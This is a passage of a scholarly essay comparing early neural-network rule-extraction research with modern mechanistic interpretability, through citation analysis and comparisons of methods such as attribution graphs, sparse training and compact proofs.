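Recollections and complaints on social media are weak evidence of what researchers had read, and reference lists are easier to check. If rule extraction directly shaped mechanistic interpretability, its best-known papers should appear in the reference lists of the newer field's founding texts, or at least of the texts that came closest to repeating the older methods.

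### Eleven works to look for

Eleven works can represent the older field. Seven extract rules or trees from feedforward networks: Saito and Nakano (1988), Fu (1991), Towell and Shavlik (1993), Thrun (1994), Craven and Shavlik (1996), d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2001), and Zilke and colleagues (2016). Omlin and Giles (1996) and Weiss and colleagues (posted in 2017, presented at a conference in 2018) extract automata. The other two, by Andrews and colleagues (1995) and Jacobsson (2005), are surveys. Including surveys makes the test fairly lenient, because citing either one would count as citing the field.

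Two papers from the newer field are especially useful to check. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, so its references give some idea of what earlier work the founders had in mind. The method in the MIPS paper turns recurrent networks into finite-state machines as a step in writing programs, so the older work is more relevant to it than to most papers in the field. The MIPS paper has two versions with different reference lists.

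| Text | Works listed | Works from the eleven | Oldest listed work on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In*, March 2020 | 44 | None | 2009 |
| Michaud and colleagues, preprint, February 2024 | 33 | None | 2020 |
| Michaud and colleagues, published version, December 2024 | 46 | Weiss and colleagues, in a sentence on related work | 1995 |

The three reference lists, two of them from the same paper, show whether rule extraction was cited in two cases where a citation would have been particularly informative. They are too small a sample to establish how often the rest of the field cites it.

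### From Hooke to deep learning

*Zoom In* cites 44 works. Half are from 2017 or later, and all but four are from 2009 to 2019. The four older works are Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings made with a microscope and first published in 1665; a 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex; Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions; and a 2001 study of how the visual cortex represents shapes. None of these four is about artificial neural networks.

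Olah's team was willing to cite old work and to look outside machine learning. Six of the references concern biological vision, and another is a textbook on biological circuits. The acknowledgements thank neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses". One of them, Brian Wandell, had urged the team in 2019 not to use tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as a stimulus varies, and to pay attention to families of related neurons. When the team sought advice from an older field that studied networks of neurons, it turned to neuroscience rather than rule extraction.

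The group seems to have been in contact with other researchers. Olah had given a keynote on the ideas at a 2019 workshop on visualisation and AI, and the team had presented them informally at two Canadian AI institutes and a centre for theoretical neuroscience. The dates fit better with the view that machine learning had lost touch with rule extraction before 2020. The list includes no research on artificial networks from before 2009, whether on rules or on anything else.

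The machine learning references also show that the work came from a tradition of visualising neural networks. The oldest is a 2009 paper on visualising what the higher layers of a deep network respond to, and many of the others also concern visualisation, including a 2013 paper on saliency maps. Decompositional rule extraction had more in common with the circuits research than saliency maps did, but it came from a tradition that the list does not cover.

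### Two versions of the MIPS paper

In the preprint, Michaud and colleagues cited nothing published before 2020. The works they cited were on average about 1.8 years old, counting back from 2024, compared with 7.6 years for machine learning preprints in 2022 in Nguyen and Eger's data. One paper can easily differ from its field's average, but these sources were very recent even for a field that mostly cites recent work.

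The preprint does cite work from outside mechanistic interpretability. Four of its 33 references are about program synthesis, and another four are about symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data, or its uses in science. But it cites no earlier work on extracting finite state machines from networks, even though the third of its method's four steps is called "finite state machine extraction".

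The published version, which appeared in the journal *Entropy* ten months later, does. Michaud and colleagues kept all 33 references and added 13, of which seven concern recurrent networks. Two of the seven are about visualising or understanding what goes on inside them. The other five connect them with finite-state machines:

- a 1995 paper by Giles, Horne and Lin on training a recurrent network to learn large finite-state machines
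- a 2017 evaluation of rule extraction from recurrent networks, which Giles co-wrote
- Weiss and colleagues' paper on learning automata from a network's answers
- a 2019 paper by Oliva and Lago-Fernández on interpreting recurrent networks as finite-state machines
- a 2022 paper by Muškardin and colleagues on learning finite-state models from recurrent networks

The published MIPS paper cites six works from before 2020, all of them among the seven references on recurrent networks added after the preprint, so only the preprint omits the automata research of the 1990s.

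Only one of these five papers is on the strict list of eleven. None of the Giles citations count, because the list includes the 1996 paper with Omlin but not the 1995 or 2017 papers. All five would count under a looser test, but none is about extracting rules or trees from feedforward networks, so neither version of the MIPS paper cites research like MofN or Trepan. A curious reader of the published version could still find that research, because the 2017 paper has "rule extraction" in its title.

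### A citation added after the method

Michaud and colleagues now describe their work as building on a "rich existing literature" about recurrent networks, including the extraction of finite-state machines.

But the method has the same four steps and solves the same tasks in both versions, so MIPS was complete before the paper included any of these references. The team may have known the older work from the start and not cited it in the preprint. If they instead learned of it later, the new references credit earlier research on the same problem but do not show that it influenced the method.

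Neither version explains the change. The preprint was marked as under review, and reviewers often ask for missing references. If a reviewer did so here, that supports part of the argument about isolation, since papers posted only on forums do not go through peer review.

Concern with AI safety did not keep the older work out of the paper by Michaud and colleagues. They added the references to automata research in the same revision that made the paper, if anything, more explicit about safety. They open the published version by noting that many AI researchers and business leaders have warned that the race towards more powerful AI could end badly for humanity, and they cite the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk. The preprint named provably safe AI systems as its ultimate goal in a closing statement on broader impact, while its introduction was about trustworthiness more generally.

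### Where the older papers were relevant

A missing reference matters more when the older work bears on a specific claim. In the published MIPS paper, Michaud and colleagues discuss other ways of automating interpretability, such as having language models label neurons or searching for the units that influence each other. They object that these methods do not describe how the states of later units are computed from those of earlier ones. This is a fair criticism of these recent methods, but MofN produced such descriptions automatically in 1993, and DeepRED did so in 2016.

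Both versions of the paper also say that earlier interpretability research typically inspected networks by hand, one case at a time. That was true of most research on circuits, but researchers had automated the extraction of automata from networks by the 1990s. Citing this older work would have shown readers more accurately what was new about MIPS, without making it less original.

*Zoom In* contains a similar case. Its central claim about circuits is that people can read algorithms from a network's weights once they know which features the weights connect. Olah's team expected something messy but found orderly structures. For example, a neuron that detects curves receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors arranged along the curve it detects. Towell and Shavlik had also read the weights of units whose meanings they knew. Their work was relevant to the claim but did not anticipate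 the result, because their units started with meanings, unlike the curve detectors.

Another omission concerns standards for judging results. *Zoom In* compares interpretability to the fields that Kuhn described as not yet having a paradigm, where researchers had not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. It mentions two common proposals for judging them, benchmarks and user studies. Olah's team preferred small, falsifiable claims, such as a prediction of what will change if someone edits a circuit's weights.

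Andrews and colleagues had proposed criteria for judging extracted rules in 1995, and researchers had measured fidelity for years. These criteria would not have settled how to judge circuits, but 25 years of experience with explicit standards in one branch of interpretability would have been useful in this discussion.

*Zoom In*, by Olah's team, proposes that different networks learn similar features and acknowledges that others had suggested this before, citing related work from 2015 to 2019. This acknowledgment makes it less likely that the team knew of similar work on rules and chose not to mention it, though it does not rule that out.

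### The families of interpretability methods

Reviews can also pass on an omission, because newcomers use them to learn which kinds of research exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* divides interpretability into four paradigms:

- **Behavioural** methods treat the model as a black box and study how its outputs depend on its inputs.
- **Attributional** methods trace an output back to individual inputs.
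- **Concept-based** methods look for high-level concepts in a model's internal representations.
- **Mechanistic** methods work upwards from features, neurons, layers and connections to find the causes of a model's outputs.

Rule extraction does not appear in this scheme, but it would fit easily. Trepan and other pedagogical methods are behavioural, while MofN could reasonably be called mechanistic. The review's passage on behavioural methods instead cites Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing credit and five publications from 2016 to 2023. The research it cites when introducing polysemantic neurons dates from 2018 or later, although Thrun had complained in 1994 that single hidden units often had no clear meaning.

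The review describes mechanistic interpretability as drawing on physics, neuroscience and systems biology. Olah's team thanked neuroscience and systems biology in 2020, and four years later the field's account of where its ideas came from was much the same.

### What a reference list leaves out

Some papers mention earlier work in the text but leave it out of their reference lists. Both versions of the MIPS paper mention Alonzo Church's work of 1957, but neither lists it as a reference. *Zoom In* mentions research on disentangling representations, which tries to make networks store different properties separately, as a possible answer to polysemantic neurons. None of the 44 titles in its reference list refers to that subject.

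Researchers can also know a paper well and forget to cite it, as the causal scrubbing team did with the work on causal abstraction. Or they can pick up an idea from a colleague, a course or a later paper without knowing where it began. An empty result on the list of eleven is therefore good evidence that a text does not acknowledge rule extraction, but only moderate evidence that rule extraction did not influence it.

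The MIPS preprint suggests that the team ignored automata extraction, but the published version suggests that they built on it, so it matters which version a reader checks.

### References in the other direction

All eleven older works appeared before the Circuits thread, so none of them could have cited it. Testing whether the thread influenced rule extraction requires rule extraction research from after March 2020.

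Friedman and colleagues' 2025 paper on GPT-2 draws openly on both fields and is the clearest example of contact between them. Geng and colleagues, writing on rule extraction, cite earlier work in that field by Fu and by Towell and Shavlik. In mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the automata research of the 1990s.

These examples show that the two literatures now have some contact, but not how common it is. Measuring that would take complete reference lists from many papers in both fields, with the papers selected by a rule fixed in advance. It would also take a comparison group, such as papers on image recognition, to show whether mechanistic interpretability researchers cite rule extraction less often than other neural network researchers do.

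The community's critics did not look much further back. The neurosymbolic research that Casper recommended in 2023 dates from 2018 to 2021, and Saphra and Wiegreffe begin their history of NLP interpretability in 2016. A safety researcher who followed all their advice would have read far more widely, but would not have reached MofN or Trepan, which are another twenty years older. Automata extraction was easier to find because Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Weiss.

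## Which lessons were found again and which were lost

A missing citation matters only if the older paper would have helped. Six lessons from rule extraction have close counterparts in mechanistic interpretability:

| Lesson from rule extraction | What happened to it | Would the older papers have saved effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Single units do not match concepts | Carried by another field | Little |
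| A description can fail where the network errs | Still unused | Yes |
| Explanations grow too large to read | Rediscovered | Little |
| Training can make networks readable | Improved on | Little |
| The observer can create the structure found | Rediscovered | Some |
| Intervals can prove behaviour | Carried by another field | Some |

A lesson is "rediscovered" if the newer researchers seem to have reached it on their own, and "carried by another field" if they could have learned it from a neighbouring subject, such as neuroscience, without reading about rule extraction.

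### Units that do not match concepts

Thrun warned in 1994 that the hidden units of an ordinary network rarely stand for clear logical entities. Olah's team described much the same problem in 2020, calling such neurons polysemantic, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation.

Sparse autoencoders are a remedy based on that explanation. They learn far more features than there are neurons, with only a few active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder with up to 30 million features, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

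Thrun's interval analysis avoids the problem by writing no rules about hidden units, so someone who read the paper in 2020 would have got a warning but no method for finding better units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, credits the same warning to Smolensky's work of 1986. The remedy came from neuroscience, where researchers had developed sparse coding to analyse recordings from brains. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of that research.

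Casper thought safety researchers had overlooked a different body of work, on disentangling representations. Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012, and by 2022 there was enough research on disentangling them for a survey. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how word embeddings store several meanings. Casper concluded that many of the safety community's contributions on the subject were not very novel.

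One reply is that most research on entanglement concerned autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own inputs. Casper agreed but did not see why this mattered. Casper also acknowledged that Olah's team had apparently known about this research and that the 2022 paper on superposition discussed it much more thoroughly.

A better reply is that the two problems differ. Suppose two neurons carry two features, each along a diagonal. Both neurons are polysemantic, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. If the same two neurons carry three features, no rotation can do this, because a plane has only two axes. Research on disentanglement mostly looked for a representation with one dimension per property, which superposition rules out. Casper's charge is therefore fairer for polysemantic neurons than for superposition. But Casper also cites Thorpe's 1989 work on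 representing more concepts than there are dimensions, so superposition had a precedent too.

Researchers may have given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in a language model's MLPs, the small networks that process each position in a text separately, are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They built a method for tracing circuits directly through these neurons. Sparsity alone doesn't make a neuron easy to interpret, but it means an explanation using neurons need not be longer than one using features.

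### Where the network is wrong

MofN's rules gave the same answer as the splice-junction network on 93% of examples, but on only 31% of the examples the network got wrong. Towell and Shavlik wrote that mismatches between the rules and the network generally come from weak links, which the rules leave out but whose effects add up.

Anthropic's attribution graphs also leave things out, but they mark the gaps. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt, with arrows for their effects on each other and on the next word. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

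1. Replace the model's MLPs with the features of the transcoder.
2. Run the prompt, and add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each node contributes to every later one.
4. Delete the nodes and arrows that matter least to the answer.

The error nodes make the output match the original model exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, so nobody can trace its contribution further back. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost every node above the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

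Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of how faithful their explanations are. The first two results below come from a small research model with 18 layers:

| What the measure tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the features, without error nodes, give the same most likely next word as the model | 50% of prompts |
| How much of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through features alone | 0.61 out of 1 |
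| Whether the graph predicts how much ablating one feature changes another | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Whether a change to the activations pushes the next layer in the same direction as in the original model | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match |

The last two measures go beyond anything in the 1993 paper because they test the mechanism as well as the answers. They also show that the discrepancies grow considerably from layer to layer. Thrun had warned that approximate rule extraction could suffer from such cumulative errors in deep networks.

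The 50% figure is less informative than Towell and Shavlik's. Ameisen and colleagues calculated it only on prompts where the model predicted the next word correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it does not measure how well the features reproduce the model's mistakes.

Another common measure, "loss recovered", has a different weakness. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which studies features shared across layers, calls this measure fidelity and defines it as

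1 − (L_ablated − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 6 when researchers zero a layer's features and is 3 when they use the partial reconstruction, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. But the loss compares predictions with the real text, not with the original model's predictions. A reconstruction that made different mistakes could still have the same average loss and score a perfect 1. In Zhou's terms, this is closer to accuracy than to fidelity.

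None of these measures separates agreement on the model's right answers from agreement on its wrong ones, though doing so would take only a second count. This is the clearest case where reading the older papers would have helped, especially for researchers who want to know why a model misbehaves.

Even perfect agreement on outputs does not guarantee the same mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a toy Boolean model with known workings and found that they could rewrite multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits with the same behavior. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, but the cross-layer transcoder moved them all to the first layer. The result is easier to read, much as DeepRED's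 merged rules were simpler in form without the hidden units, but it may misrepresent how the model works.

### Explanations too large to read

Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. A dictionary of 30 million features is about 75,000 times as long as that list of rules, and it doesn't include the connections between features.

Nobody has to read the whole dictionary to explain one answer, because only about a hundred features are active at each position in a text. The graph for a short prompt can still have millions of arrows. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%, but the remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four pruning levels. The completeness score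 measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and not from errors or deleted nodes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Users of Trepan faced the same choice in 1996 when they decided how large a tree to grow. Ameisen and colleagues added a way to keep the problem small by explaining one prompt at a time. The resulting attribution graph applies only to that prompt, whereas Saito and Nakano's rules were meant to apply to every patient. Ameisen's team also tried to interpret the connections between features independently of any prompt. This worked for adding small numbers, where features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features that promote a number ending in 5. Elsewhere they mostly found such connections difficult to understand.

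Larger dictionaries bring a further difficulty, because their features become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To make graphs readable, they grouped related features by hand into "supernodes", which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

MofN had automated a simpler version of this task by grouping conditions with similar weights. *Interactions between crosscoder features* similarly clusters modern features by how strongly they interfere with each other at the same neurons, and the resulting groups were meaningful. MofN might have led researchers to look for such a method earlier, but its procedure would not have worked here, because features with similar weights at one neuron need not have related meanings.

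Knowing the older work would probably have saved little effort overall. Anyone who opens an attribution graph can see that it is too large, and no paper from the 1990s had a solution for millions of features.

### Training networks to be readable

KBANN made networks readable by building them from known rules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made networks readable without starting from rules. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

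They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did it well enough. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies that type to the end of the text.

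A second circuit shows how a readable mechanism can be used to predict a model's errors. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would therefore make the model close one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

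The older researchers had already identified the main ingredient, sparse connections. Thrun wrote in 1994 that sparse connections and binary activations make it easier to extract rules unit by unit. Towell and Shavlik shrank all weights slightly during training, as Hinton had suggested in 1989 to make networks more interpretable. The related-work section of Gao and colleagues' paper goes back to pruning methods from 1990 and 1993 but does not mention rule extraction. Gao and colleagues also found that some features were neither fully on nor fully off, so a complete explanation has to account for their strength, which MofN could not have done.

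Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went further and looked for a rule for each weight. They zeroed the weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python conditions to describe those places, such as "the previous symbol is a quotation mark and this one is a word". To pass, a condition had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect when they kept the weight only where the condition held, and no more than 25% when they kept it only where the condition failed. They rejected conditions that held at more than half of all positions.

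They tested the weights of two sparse and two dense models, ignoring weights of exactly zero:

| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the condition | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

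Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable short description. The drop between the columns shows that, without the test on new text, Pythia would have seemed to have 30 times as many interpretable weights as it reliably does.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a special model a downside, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. The team also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In early tests, changing a quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense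 model made the dense model more likely to use the other type of mark.

Removing weights after training may not be enough to make a network's computation more modular. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

KBANN would not have been a shortcut, because it needs a roughly correct set of rules to start from, and nobody has one for writing Python or English. Sparse training removes that requirement, which is an improvement on the older method. But the units no longer get their names from the rules, so researchers have to work out the names and test them.

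### Structure that the search creates

Gao and colleagues criticised earlier research on circuits for explaining models in terms of learned features, because the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. Kolen had made a similar objection to extracted automata in 1993. A few months after Gao and colleagues published their criticism, the same doubt arose about their own sparse circuits.

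A replication by Drori (2026), *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that the circuits look interpretable. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

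Some nodes also changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. In another case, the original model used attention to find the name in the sentence, while the pruned model attended equally to every word and relied on nodes that responded only to names.

Drori's most telling test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the pruning examples, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that performed well enough on the pruning examples. Many of those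 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, so the model could not have been using them.

Part of the problem is that the pruning method looks for a small circuit that performs the task well, rather than one that gives the same answers as the model. This repeats the confusion Zhou described between a good classifier and an explanation of the network.

Researchers use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that looks convincing but does not hold up. Casper warned of one such illusion in 2023, citing a 2020 result by Ramanujan and colleagues. They made networks with random weights perform a task by deleting connections, without training the weights. A random network has learned nothing, so the structure in the pruned version must come from the search for which connections to delete.

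The criticism has limits. Drori mostly replaced deleted activations with zero, but thought that using each node's average activation, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. Drori considered the pruning method flawed but drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. A commenter who had seen similar effects in other work explained that a search can choose deletions whose effects cancel each other out. The commenter recommended deleting random sets of nodes, or sets chosen to make the explanation fail.

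Kolen's paper contains no such tests and is about dividing a continuous space rather than deleting nodes, but it would have given readers a reason to try nonsense tasks and random networks from the start. In later research on automata, Weiss and colleagues followed another useful principle, which was to separate two states only when the network's outputs required it.

### From intervals to compact proofs

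Thrun used intervals to prove that a rule held for every input in a region. Intervals have since become a standard tool in neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's outputs for whole sets of inputs. It is unclear how much Thrun influenced this field, since interval arithmetic is older than both.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network's mechanism can shorten proofs of its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All of them learned the same method, in which the attention head gives exponentially more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to.

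The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, or nearly 17 million. A shorter one uses the structure of the network. For these transformers, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself. Still shorter proofs use the explanation of the attention head and assume the worst about everything it leaves out:

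| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of the attention head | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Thrun's proofs, which used interval analysis, did not identify the network's algorithm, but here a better account of the algorithm allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. The length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used to test the explanation.

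These proofs, like Thrun's, can be too cautious. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated several matrices and assumed the worst about how the small errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They discuss verification as related work but not rule extraction. They might have learned of this problem from Thrun's paper, but its suggested solution was only an idea for future research: analysing several layers together with nonlinear optimisation.

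Complete proofs are still infeasible for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build a proof automatically from learned features, which would avoid having to write one by hand for each model. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove statements about individual attention heads. Suppose a head divides its attention among three words, and its shares lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The first word must get the most attention, because the shares add up to 1. With at least 0.5 going to the first word and at least 0.2 to the third, at most 0.3 is left for the second. Looking at each interval separately would miss this, since the first two shares could then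 both be 0.5. Using such relationships avoids some of the excessive caution in Thrun's method.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied this to two heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had both labelled as attending to an earlier copy of a repeated word. They checked whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input could change each head's main target. For one head, they proved for all 60 prompts that they could not. For the other, they could prove this for only one prompt. With the input unchanged, the first head attended to the earlier copy on all 60 prompts and the second on 36.

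The regions are very small, however. The researchers estimate that changes two to four times as large would span only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proofs do not cover replacing even one word. One of Thrun's rules covered 17.1% of all the robot arm's positions, but his network had only five hidden units.
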